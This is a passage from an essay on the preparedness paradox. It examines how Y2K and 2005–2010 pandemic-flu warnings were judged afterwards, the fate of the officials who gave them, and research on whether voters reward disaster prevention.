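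He fared badly, but the government took his warning seriously and eventually spent £58 million on Action 2000, compared with the £170,000 that had launched the taskforce. For each of 25 sectors of essential services, a designated body commissioned an independent assessment, and Action 2000 published the results as colours, with blue meaning no risk of serious disruption. By the end of November 1999 every sector was blue. Officials had decided at the start to be open about progress, partly because openness made scare stories harder to write. They also thought people would not believe a message with no bad news in it. They put out information steadily through 1999 because a single campaign in December might itself have caused alarm. But national newspapers took little interest in good news, so Action 2000 paid for advertisements and the government sent a leaflet to all 26 million homes.

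Guenier continued as an outside critic and drew on the government's published reports. In November 1998 Taskforce 2000 criticised the Home Office's progress, and the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, replied that most of its concerns came from misreading the reports, according to Hansard. Guenier also accused the government of deliberately misleading the public. Lawrence reported in the trade press that Guenier cited unpublished official research in which a fifth of the country's 500 largest companies had not finished listing their computer equipment. The foreword to the British review thanks Cruickshank and his managing director by name, but not Guenier.

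### What the others paid and gained

In his first interview, Koskinen called the post "the great bag holder job of all time", as he later recalled in NPR's *New IRS Chief John Koskinen*. He expected people to ask who was in charge if things went badly, and to ask what the fuss had been about if things went well. The second prediction came true, but it did his career no visible harm. In 2000 he became deputy mayor and city administrator of Washington, as Route Fifty's *Former Y2K czar John Koskinen takes post in D.C. government* reported. He went on to run the mortgage company Freddie Mac during the housing crisis and then the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. Twelve years after the date change, Federal Computer Week's *John Koskinen* included him among the people who had left their mark on federal computing.

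Several things protected Koskinen. Others had raised the alarm before he arrived, and his task was to deal with the threat and calm people down. A presidential order backed him, and Congress was pressing for the same work. He had spent his career on rescues lasting three or four years, so, unlike Sencer, he had no long-held post to lose. The Senate resolution that created Bennett's committee gave Bennett similar protection. When the committee closed on 29 February 2000, as its charter required, Bennett shared the credit with Moynihan, Horn, Koskinen and others.

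Koskinen worried that people might not take the next warning seriously. "Perhaps one thing about Y2K was that we did it too well," he said in Government Technology's *The Lessons of Y2K*. When a new crisis came, people might remember that officials had given the same warning about Y2K and forget the repairs that followed. He thought computer security was that next crisis, and expected that people would act only after a major failure.

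De Jager had no public office and no institution to share the blame. He recalls that people laughed at him at first, then called him a fear monger once they saw that he was right. After the date passed, he says, they called him and the others who had worked on the problem "charlatans, and scam artists". In 1999 reporters kept asking whether it would be safe to fly on New Year's Eve. He said yes, but they were suspicious when he added that he planned to spend the night in an Irish pub, so he spent midnight on an aeroplane over Newfoundland. He had also made the problem his full-time work, which left him open to the critics' charge that the whole business was profiting from the scare. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had dismissed the threat all along, said that many firms had made a great deal of money out of fear.

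### Was there a disaster to avert?

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Gartner, a research firm, put the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Some of this money went on new equipment that organisations would have bought anyway. British central government, local councils, the health service in England and Action 2000 together spent just under £1 billion, close to what the trade department had forecast in 1997.

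John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued at the time that most of this effort was unnecessary, and he made the case again twenty-five years later in *Y2K*. He thought systems that depended critically on exact dates needed repair in advance. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means correcting faults only once they appear, as organisations do with other bugs. His best evidence is that Italy, Russia and the small businesses that did little to prepare had no serious trouble. Governments had advised travellers to avoid both countries, embassies had sent staff home, and experts had expected small businesses to collapse in large numbers.

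He also points to how few failures occurred in 1999. Computers often work with future dates, so Gartner had expected around 30% of failures to occur before the year 2000. If unrepaired systems had been headed for ten serious failures, each with an independent 30% chance of occurring early, the chance of seeing none before 2000 would have been 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, drew the same inference at the time. He told Columbia Engineering that the expected flood of failures had not come, so he was fairly confident that all would be well, though he still filled his baths with water.

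This argument is weakest for embedded chips, which Gartner expected to fail mainly at midnight. The forecasts for these chips were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% would fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, a rate at least 2,000 times lower, according to the Senate Special Committee. Thomas (2017) cites British figures that are even higher than the forecasts, with about 5% of embedded systems failing tests in 1997 and more than half of the sophisticated ones. The figures may differ because the tests measured different things. For example, a lift whose chip shows the wrong year fails a compliance test but still runs.

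Defenders of the spending first cite the faults that programmers found. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35% needed fixing. The Inland Revenue, the British tax authority, spent £30 million on repairs and estimated that a failure of its main collection systems might have cost ten times as much. On those figures, the repairs were worth making if the chance of such a failure was above one in ten, which is easy to believe for a tax system built around dates.

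They also cite actual failures. A US military system for processing satellite intelligence went down on New Year's Eve and did not fully recover until 3 January. Equipment that warns pilots of dangerous winds stopped for about two hours at eight sites, which could have mattered in bad weather. Medicare contractors received more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and hospitals that had not updated their software. These cases prove that the fault was real, but they are weaker evidence that it would have been catastrophic, since technicians corrected most of the problems within days. However, far more technicians than usual were on duty that night, and each had only a few failures to deal with. Repairs would have been slower if everyone had waited for their systems to fail and then tried to fix them at once.

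The defenders find it hardest to explain why countries that started late fared so well, which the Senate committee admitted was "somewhat surprising". The committee offered several reasons. Late starters could use software tools and methods American companies had already developed. Multinational firms repaired their own sites abroad and pushed local suppliers to do the same. Some organisations set their clocks back, and others switched to manual operation for the night. Many of these countries also relied less on computers than the United States did. Countries did share what they knew. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, though Koskinen guessed that half of the delegates didn't know why they were there. More than 170 countries came the following June, and nearly all had serious programmes under way.

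If that account is right, Italy's quiet New Year isn't evidence that the first countries to act wasted their money, because they had paid for the tools that others used. It does show that a country could start late and do well. Borrowed tools don't explain why small firms that had done nothing survived. In October 1999 one in seven small and medium-sized British businesses was still not on course to be ready. Some may have finished in the last ten weeks, but no wave of bankruptcies followed among the rest, so the gravest part of Guenier's warning was mistaken.

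Hidden failures are not a good defence of the argument either, because a company can hide only problems that its customers don't notice. Some failures still went unreported. Thirty-two governments reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, even though news agencies had found some in their countries, and De Jager is surely right that no bank would call the New York Times to announce it couldn't move money between accounts.

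The warnings seem to have been partly justified and partly a false alarm. Large organisations whose software depended on dates, such as banks, tax offices and benefit agencies, would probably have had serious trouble without the repairs, and Quiggin accepts that for them the work was important and successful. The threat from embedded chips, and to small firms with simple systems, was mostly a false alarm. Because nothing dramatic happened in either group, the preparedness paradox made the whole effort look like a response to a false alarm. Quiggin complains that the sceptics got "vindication, but no credit", so they didn't benefit from disbelieving the warnings either.

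The Senate committee defended the spending on the basis of what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999, when the risks of doing nothing seemed too great to accept. Decisions made under uncertainty can fairly be judged this way, and most of the early repairs were justified by that standard. Checking office microwave ovens is harder to defend. Quiggin remembers such checks from the board of a government body that had no date-critical systems. The preset review points that GAO recommended after swine flu would have suited the embedded chips well, but reliable failure rates became available only in the last months of 1999, too late to save much money.

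## 2005 to 2010: pandemic influenza plans and a pandemic milder than feared

Unlike the year 2000 problem that John Koskinen worked on, an influenza pandemic has no fixed date. In late 2003 a new strain of bird flu, H5N1, emerged in Asia, killing millions of poultry and some of the people who caught it from them. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations (UN) health agency, feared that a mutation could let it pass easily from person to person. Over the next few years governments wrote plans, bought drugs and warned the public of a pandemic on the scale of 1918. A different and much milder virus caused the 2009 pandemic, and the people who had given the warnings had to account for them.

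### Nabarro's 150 million

On 29 September 2005 the UN put David Nabarro, a British public health expert at WHO, in charge of its work on bird and human influenza. At a news conference that day he said he was nearly certain a pandemic would come soon and that it could kill anywhere from 5 million to 150 million people, according to CIDRAP (2005), the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The higher figure was about three times the usual high estimate of deaths in the 1918 pandemic. He said the toll could be that high if governments failed to act at once, the NZ Herald reported.

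Journalists deluged WHO with questions, and the next day a WHO spokesman made a surprise appearance at the UN's regular press briefing to play down the figure of 150 million deaths. WHO now called 2 million to 7.4 million deaths a reasonable working forecast, RTÉ's *WHO revises Avian Flu forecasts* reported. But its spokesman Dick Thompson said that nobody could estimate the toll and that "you could pick almost any number", according to AP's *U.N. health agency* (2005). WHO did not say that 150 million was wrong. Fox News' *WHO Allays Bird Flu Fears, Revising Epidemic Predictions* reported that scientists' estimates ran from under 2 million to 360 million, and that WHO's own chief for the Asia-Pacific region had spoken of 100 million the year before. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed between one and four million people between them, so WHO's range allowed for another pandemic like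 those but not for one like the 1918 pandemic.

WHO, Nabarro's employer, publicly contradicted him within a day of his appointment, but he kept the post. Less than a week later he was saying that a pandemic was a question of when, not if, according to RFE/RL (2005). WHO had objected to his number, an acknowledgement of how bad a pandemic could get, but not to his prediction that one would come. He was right about that but wrong in expecting H5N1 to cause it, and the pandemic killed far fewer than 5 million people.

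### Leavitt's tins of tuna

In the United States, Michael Leavitt, health secretary under President George W. Bush, led the work on a federal pandemic plan that included $7.4 billion in funding and new vaccine factories, according to the Deseret News. After one of his speeches on preparing for a pandemic, in Cheyenne, Wyoming, a reporter asked how people should build up an emergency food supply. As he recalled in a speech in May 2006, he told her to buy an extra tin whenever she bought tuna and put it under her bed, and said much the same about powdered milk, when he could simply have suggested buying a little extra food that would keep. The television comedian Jay Leno was soon joking about it.

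The advice was sensible and inexpensive to follow, but people laughed at the part about the bed. Leavitt seems to have suffered nothing worse than that joke, which he was happy to repeat at his own expense. His plan had the president's support and a large budget, so it didn't depend on whether the public took his shopping advice seriously.

In 2020 he told a Senate committee that "everything we do before a pandemic will seem alarmist" and that everything done afterwards will seem inadequate. He had made the same point that March in an interview carried by South Carolina Public Radio (2020). His point describes Covid-19 well, but it doesn't fit the 2009 pandemic, after which people complained that governments had done too much.

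### Donaldson and the 65,000 deaths

British planners worked from a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst outcome that experts judge plausible and is not a forecast. A planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) based this scenario on the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century. Up to 50% of the population could fall ill, and up to 2.5% of those could die. In a country of 60 million people, that would mean up to 30 million ill and 750,000 dead. The document said it was "relatively unlikely" that both rates would be so high at once. Another document in the Inquiry's evidence told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks, and to expect national help with anything worse.

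The word "reasonable" in "reasonable worst case" is misleading, because a scenario made of several pessimistic assumptions is much less likely than any one of them. Suppose an illness rate as high as 50% and a death rate as high as 2.5% each have a one in ten chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a hundred. Deirdre Hine, a doctor who reviewed the response to the 2009 pandemic for the UK's four governments, criticised the term in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010). She found that the people she asked generally agreed it was unhelpful because it made an extremely unlikely event sound fairly likely.

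The new virus, an H1N1 strain known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. On 11 June WHO declared a pandemic, a term that describes how widely a disease has spread, not how severe it is. Many people took it to mean a very severe disease, partly because the British government had publicly named pandemic influenza as the leading threat to the country the year before. At the end of June the government's scientific advisers urgently asked modellers for new planning figures. On 6 July the UK's death toll stood at ten. On 16 July England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, gave journalists the modellers' reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths.

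Donaldson took great care to explain that 65,000 deaths was a figure for planning and not a prediction, and some journalists reported it that way. Others wrote alarming headlines, and many people thought the government expected that many deaths. The figure did help the officials it was meant for, who checked whether each region could cope with that many funerals. By August every region had a plan to do so. The UK had recorded 457 deaths by 18 March 2010, so the worst case was about 140 times the recorded toll.

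The modellers could not have given a good forecast in July, because a death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of infections, and nobody knew how many people had been infected. Many infected people had no symptoms and never saw a doctor, and far more people than expected were already immune to viruses of this kind. If ten people die among 10,000 known cases, the death rate looks like 0.1%, but if another 90,000 people caught the virus without knowing it, the true rate is 0.01%.

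The modellers had much better data by the end of the first wave, and they forecast the second very accurately. The government never used those forecasts in public. It went on publishing only the worst case, which it lowered in September and October, while people could see that most cases were mild. Hine thought this gap between the published figures and what people saw could have damaged the government's credibility. She recommended publishing best estimates regularly, so that no single figure would be news, and reconsidering the phrase "reasonable worst case".

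Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective" overall. It cost £1.2 billion, including about £655 million spent on preparations before the virus appeared, according to Williams (2010) in the magazine Public Finance. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* compared the 65,000 with the 457 and called the warnings far too pessimistic. Hine did criticise how ministers made their decisions. On 11 May they chose to buy vaccine for the whole population before officials had set out the options, and one of the two manufacturers, GSK, would not agree to a clause letting the government cancel. She didn't criticise the choice itself, because she accepted that vaccine was insurance against a much worse virus.

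The 65,000 figure did Donaldson no visible harm, and Hine reported particular praise for his communication. He had briefed journalists every week from 2 July until mid-January, so they could ask what a number meant. A committee had also produced the figure using a method that the government had adopted long before the outbreak, which gave him institutional cover that Nabarro had lacked in 2005.

### The charges against WHO

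WHO faced much harsher accusations than Donaldson did. In January 2010 several members of the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, accused WHO of wasting public money to the benefit of vaccine makers. The assembly's health committee followed up in June with a text by Paul Flynn, a British MP. Flynn argued that WHO had distorted the priorities of health services across Europe and provoked unjustified fear, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010).

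On the same day, the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation by Cohen and Carter (2010), *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*. It reported that some of the scientists who wrote WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it, and that WHO had never publicly disclosed this. The 2004 guidance recommended, among other things, that countries consider buying antiviral drugs and vaccines. The BMJ's editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, cited a JP Morgan estimate that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from vaccines alone. WHO had also kept secret the names of the emergency committee members who advised its director-general, Margaret Chan, to declare the pandemic.

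Nobody seriously disputes the payments, and WHO should have published them. But Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* pointed out that the scientists had declared their interests elsewhere, so the failure to disclose was WHO's. The committee's secrecy is harder to judge, because it was meant to keep out commercial influence. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that the chairman, MacKenzie, said only his name was public, so only he could have been approached, and he had not been. Outsiders could not check his explanation.

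Medical Xpress (2010) noted that the BMJ article suggested, without direct evidence, that the money had changed decisions. Mara (2010), in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, reported that Chan wrote that commercial interests had entered her decision-making "not for one second". Scientists who wrote guidance in 2004 might have made governments keener to stockpile drugs, but they can't have had the 2009 virus in mind.

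WHO asked a committee of outside experts to review its performance, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had investigated the 1976 swine flu programme with Richard Neustadt. According to AP (2011), the committee's draft report said that WHO had done well in many ways, but that its definition of a pandemic was "needlessly complex", that it should not have kept its advisers' names secret, and that it had managed their potential conflicts of interest poorly. The draft cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). WHO had commissioned the review, which is a reason for some caution about that finding, but not about the criticisms. The committee also warned that tens of millions could die in a severe pandemic and that the world was not ready for one.

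Flynn's charge of unjustified fear rests largely on how mild the virus turned out to be. In June 2009 it was spreading around the world, as the definition of a pandemic required, and nobody could yet measure its death rate. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German expert on risk communication, made a better criticism, which would have been just as fair if the virus had been deadly. He told Cohen and Carter that WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of two billion likely cases, and that the problem was its failure to communicate uncertainty, not the difficulty of doing so.

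### Bachelot's 94 million doses

Roselyne Bachelot, the French health minister, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine from four companies in the summer of 2009. She explained the figure under oath eleven years later, in *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), the transcript of a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Experts then thought each person would need two doses, so the order would cover 47 million people. Clinics would waste about a tenth of the doses because staff have to throw away opened vials at the end of the day, which left enough for roughly 42 million. France had about 65 million people, and her ministry assumed a third of them would refuse the vaccine even in a serious pandemic.

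Far more than a third refused vaccination. The minister later told the Assemblée nationale that she cancelled 50 million doses on 4 January 2010, when European regulators indicated that one dose could be enough. By then most people had lost interest. France recorded 312 deaths, according to *Grippe : la crise de confiance* in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The newspaper also described how flattering coverage of the minister quickly turned hostile when the expected catastrophe didn't arrive.

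Le Quotidien du Médecin's *H1N1 : la gestion Bachelot épinglée par la Cour des comptes* reported that the Court of Auditors, which checks French public spending, put the bill at €662.6 million, well above the €510 million the minister had announced, and that only 5.4 million people had been vaccinated. Clinics used 13.4% of the 44 million doses delivered. Doses cost €7.20 each on average, but the cost per dose administered was at least €61, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un rapport accusateur sur la négociation des vaccins*.

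Both houses of parliament held inquiries. After a referral from the auditors, police questioned Bachelot's chief of staff and another senior aide, though nothing came of it. Bachelot told the 2020 hearing that the mockery and accusations had been so violent and unfair that her family suffered.

Some of the criticism was sound regardless of how severe the pandemic turned out to be. The auditors argued that uncertainty was a reason to build flexibility into the contracts, and that the government had cancelled too late. The General Accounting Office had similarly recommended, after 1976, set points at which to reconsider. Bachelot had also kept family doctors out of the vaccination campaign and used special centres, which the interior ministry helped to run. She had a practical reason, since the first vaccine came in indivisible boxes of 500 doses. But the decision offended the doctors, whom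 patients were most likely to ask for advice.

The complaint that she bought too much vaccine depends on hindsight. As an invented example, suppose a severe pandemic had made a quarter of the French population ill and killed 2% of them, roughly the death rate of 1918, causing 325,000 deaths. If vaccination could have prevented half of those deaths, and there was a 1% chance that the virus would turn so deadly, the vaccine would have saved 1,625 lives on average. The vaccines finally cost €382.7 million, or about €235,000 for each life. The calculation assumes people would have come forward in time and leaves out the cost of the vaccination centres, but the purchase doesn't look reckless.

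Other governments bought more vaccine per inhabitant. Bachelot listed 34 million doses for 17 million people in the Netherlands, 16 million for 8 million in Austria and 130 million in Britain, and said only in France had the purchase caused a scandal. The British case partly supports her, since Hine defended a larger order. One difference may be that in Britain a medical officer and a scientific committee stood between ministers and the public. Bachelot says people urged her to shelter behind WHO, but she refused because she had made the decisions freely and they were hers. Her refusal was honourable, but it gave up the institutional protection she had.

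She left the health ministry in late 2010. The pandemic was one reason, but according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le pire et le meilleur*, she had also spent months fighting hospital doctors and private practitioners over a health system reform. She left politics in 2012.

### What became of the masks

Bachelot believed in masks as well as vaccines. By her own count, she left her successors 2.2 billion masks, including 500 million that she had bought at the end of the pandemic. When Covid-19 reached France in January 2020, the state had about 100 million.

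*Santé publique*, a report for a French Senate inquiry (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), traced how France's mask stock shrank. The stock of FFP2 masks, which fit closely and filter the air the wearer breathes in, fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. Officials justified this by citing a 2011 expert opinion and a 2013 government doctrine that made employers responsible for protecting their own staff, though neither text called for abandoning the stock. In 2018 inspectors rejected about 610 million surgical masks under a 2014 quality standard. The director general of health, the ministry's top public health official, ordered only 50 million replacements, with another 50 million if the budget allowed, and did not tell the minister that the stock would stay so small. Rebuilding it to a billion masks in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million for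 the same number during the Covid-19 crisis.

Some direct evidence suggests that the ridicule of 2010 contributed. The official who became director general of health soon afterwards told the Assemblée nationale that he remembered a general distrust of preparedness, especially of the stockpiles. Most people thought the government had done a lot in 2009, perhaps too much, and at great expense. Bachelot could understand that some of her successors might have seen more risk in doing too much than too little. *Xavier Bertrand et Marisol Touraine nient être responsables de la pénurie*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reported that an unnamed insider had defended the decisions of 2011 to the news agency AFP by saying that France had just thrown away 95 million doses of useless vaccine. France had received fewer than half that many.

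But distrust left over from 2009 can't be the whole explanation, and it is weakest for the decision that mattered most, in 2018. The former head of the public health agency told deputies that many of the people involved doubted that masks were any use to the general population, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*. In August 2018 a group of experts led by Jean-Paul Stahl, an infectious disease specialist, did recommend a billion masks. A deputy's question to the Assemblée nationale quoted the group's view that a stock should be treated like an insurance premium, paid in the hope of never needing the insurance. The Senate's investigators found emails showing that the director general had the group's wording changed before publication, from a "stock" of a billion masks to a "need" for a billion. The ridicule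 of 2010 probably made a small stock easier to defend, but nobody has shown that it was the deciding factor.

### Bachelot's return

Within weeks of Covid-19's arrival, commentators who had mocked Bachelot wrote that she had been right too early. At the hearing in July 2020, deputies from several parties complimented her, and one who had been a trainee care assistant in 2009 said the new virus had proved Bachelot right. A few days later she returned to government as culture minister. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Revoilà Bachelot* attributed her return partly to the new view of her record, and cited a poll that made her the third most popular politician in France, with 49% approval.

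The new verdict relied on hindsight as much as the old one had. The shortage of masks in 2020 is good evidence that France should have kept its masks, but it has no bearing on whether 94 million doses was the right vaccine order for a different virus in 2009. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Faut-il vraiment applaudir Roselyne Bachelot ?* made a similar objection and pointed out that Poland's health minister, Ewa Kopacz, had refused the manufacturers' terms and saved her country millions of euros. Kopacz's decision would have looked much worse if the virus had become deadlier that winter. Asked in 2020 what she could have done better, Bachelot said that she had not bought enough vaccine, and that it had been a gamble to assume a third of the population would refuse it.

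## What studies since 2009 have found about public judgement of warnings and prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared election results with US federal spending on disasters and found evidence that voters don't reward governments for preparing. Many political scientists took this finding as the reason governments neglect prevention, though later surveys have found that prevention is popular. Most of this research concerns spending rather than warnings, but an official who warns is usually asking for money and needs to know how voters will judge a government that provides it.

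### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

For nearly all of the 3,141 counties and similar units in the United States, Healy and Malhotra matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with what the federal government had spent there in the three years before each vote. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning, and tested whether the president's party did better where either kind of spending had risen. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not distort the result.

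When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Only payments made directly to individuals won votes, while money for shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Spending on preparedness had a slightly negative estimated effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

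From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received about 1.8% more relief, but preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness saves about $15 in future damage. They found that an increase of 1% in preparedness spending over two presidential terms, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next term by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar in one term. Flood defences last longer than that, so they added the savings from later terms, dividing by about 1.48 for each term to allow for interest and wear:

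7.37 × (1/1.48 + 1/1.48² + 1/1.48³ + …) = 7.37 / 0.48 ≈ 15

This often-repeated figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and governments probably build the most useful defences first, so the next dollar would save less. Even a saving of $3 per dollar would be a good return, though politicians had no electoral reason to spend the money.

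### Five explanations for the missing reward

Healy and Malhotra listed five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore preparedness, and tested most of them.

| Explanation | Reasoning | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | A relief payment goes to one household, while everyone shares a flood defence | Partly supported, since only direct payments won votes |
| Visibility | News coverage favours rescues over planning | Larger projects won no more votes than small ones, but the researchers could not measure news coverage |
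| Delayed credit | The benefit may come under a later president | Projects begun and finished within one term won no votes either |
| Unseen alternative | Nobody can observe the damage that would have happened | No direct test |
| Shortsightedness | Voters care most about immediate benefits | Spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years |

Voters cannot see what would have happened without prevention, which is another form of the preparedness paradox. The test of shortsightedness is the weakest because it measures whether voters forget spending quickly, not whether they undervalue benefits years away. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that the most patient gave about two percentage points more of a disaster budget to preparedness than the least patient. Impatience therefore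 seems to matter only a little.

Healy and Malhotra also described a case in which voters may have noticed disaster preparation. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a programme called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. The agency chose the communities, so something else about them may explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

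### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offered a mathematical model in which voters reason perfectly and still don't reward prevention. Voters in the model don't know politicians' motives. According to the summary in Hartmann (2023), *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, they can see how much a politician spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens and what relief follows, but they don't know how likely the disaster was. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention spending, and will therefore spend even when voters gain nothing.

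In a simplified version with invented numbers, 20% of politicians are corrupt and prevention is worthwhile in half of all terms. Only the politician in office can tell which terms those are.

1. If honest politicians spend whenever prevention is worthwhile and corrupt ones always spend, spending occurs in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of terms. A third of the spenders (0.2 / 0.6) are corrupt.
2. An untried challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt. A voter who wants an honest leader will therefore replace a politician who spent and keep one who didn't.
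3. Honest politicians who want to stay in office stop spending, even when the threat is real. Spending then looks worse still, because only the corrupt would do it.
4. Corrupt politicians who value office more than the profits stop too. Now nobody spends, and voters learn nothing about anyone's motives. The incumbent is as good a bet as any challenger, so voters keep the incumbent.

In the end, voters know they are getting too little prevention, yet they re-elect the politicians responsible and would vote out anyone who provided more. Gailmard and Patty reached the same conclusion in their full model. The result depends on how much honest politicians want to stay in office. One who cared enough about the danger would spend the money on prevention and lose the election.

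This model fits several earlier cases better than the idea that voters are shortsighted. Critics accused Peter de Jager of profiting from the year 2000 scare, British ministers distrusted a taskforce backed by a software trade association, and members of the Council of Europe's assembly accused the World Health Organization of serving vaccine makers. In each case the critics could not easily check the size of the threat, so they looked at who stood to gain from the warnings.

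Andrews, Delton and Kline tested this suspicion experimentally in *Who Do You Trust* (2023). Some participants played leaders, who knew the cost of preventing a disaster and could exaggerate it to the others. In some versions of the game, the leader benefited if the others contributed too much. Participants trusted leaders less and contributed less in those versions, so they were responding to the rules rather than distrusting leaders in general. An official who can show that they cannot profit from a warning may therefore find people more willing to pay for prevention.

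### What Americans say they want

Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' wishes from election results, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, and registered their main hypotheses in advance, which limits the temptation to look for favourable results afterwards. Asked whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Strong majorities chose prevention even among Trump voters, people with little trust in government and those who saw no need to rely on experts.

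People often approve of good things when they cost nothing, so the researchers reminded respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes. They also gave them several reasons to prefer relief, which reduced support for putting prevention first from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55, after respondents read reasons for prevention. Before mentioning either policy, the researchers asked what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% of respondents mentioned prevention and 33% relief, so many people think about prevention without prompting.

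In the experiment that matters most to politicians, respondents judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had either raised disaster spending, by increasing taxes and cutting other programmes, or declined to do so. Raising prevention spending increased the share who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while raising relief spending increased it by only 1.5 points. On the full scale of voting intentions, the gain from prevention was 3.3 times the gain from relief. Each respondent judged four versions of the governor and might have guessed what the researchers were looking for, but the result held when the researchers counted only each person's first answer.

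Gilens and colleagues also found 11 referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve money or measures solely for natural disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them (82%). They approved 75% of all referendums referred by legislatures, a rate at which about eight of the 11 would have passed. Eleven cases are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but they suggest that it isn't a liability. The measures included $800 million for flood projects in Texas and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey.

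Both studies discuss Proposition 1E, a flood-defence funding measure that Californians approved in 2006 with 64% of the vote, but the researchers drew opposite lessons from it. Gilens and colleagues took the result as confirmation that surveys predict behaviour, because 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion had told pollsters they would support the measure. Healy and Malhotra saw it as a short-lived effect of Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before and featured in the official argument for the measure. They noted that concern about flood protection faded even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents there named levees and pumps as one of the two top priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed, so the fall was probably less steep than it looks.

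Support for prevention also fell in the newer surveys, by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, about twice the fall for relief. But respondents still strongly preferred prevention in 2023, when Covid-19 was no longer prominent. A disaster may therefore be one reason people are willing to pay, but not the only one.

### Legislators' view of the voters

Legislators seem to believe Healy and Malhotra's account of voters. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. According to Gilens and colleagues' description of the same research, Anderson's team told members of the public how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, and how much damage it had suffered.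 On average, respondents wanted the state to spend about six times as much on each. State legislators wrongly thought that their constituents put relief first, and gave more weight to public support for relief than for prevention.

Gilens and colleagues cite two other findings that suggest such beliefs affect decisions. Canadian local politicians were more supportive of long-term investment if they thought voters looked beyond the short term, but those who already wanted long-term spending may have preferred to believe that voters agreed with them. The second finding is stronger evidence because it comes from a randomized experiment. Researchers told some local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding, and those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

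The misjudgement can sustain itself. Legislators who expect no thanks for preparation won't advertise it, and voters can't reward preparation they never hear about. The next election then seems to confirm that voters don't care.

### How both results could be true

Gilens and colleagues think that voters want prevention but rarely learn who has provided it. The survey told their respondents what the governor had done, but voters in the counties Healy and Malhotra studied had to find out for themselves about grants for flood maps or firefighter training, which rarely make the news.

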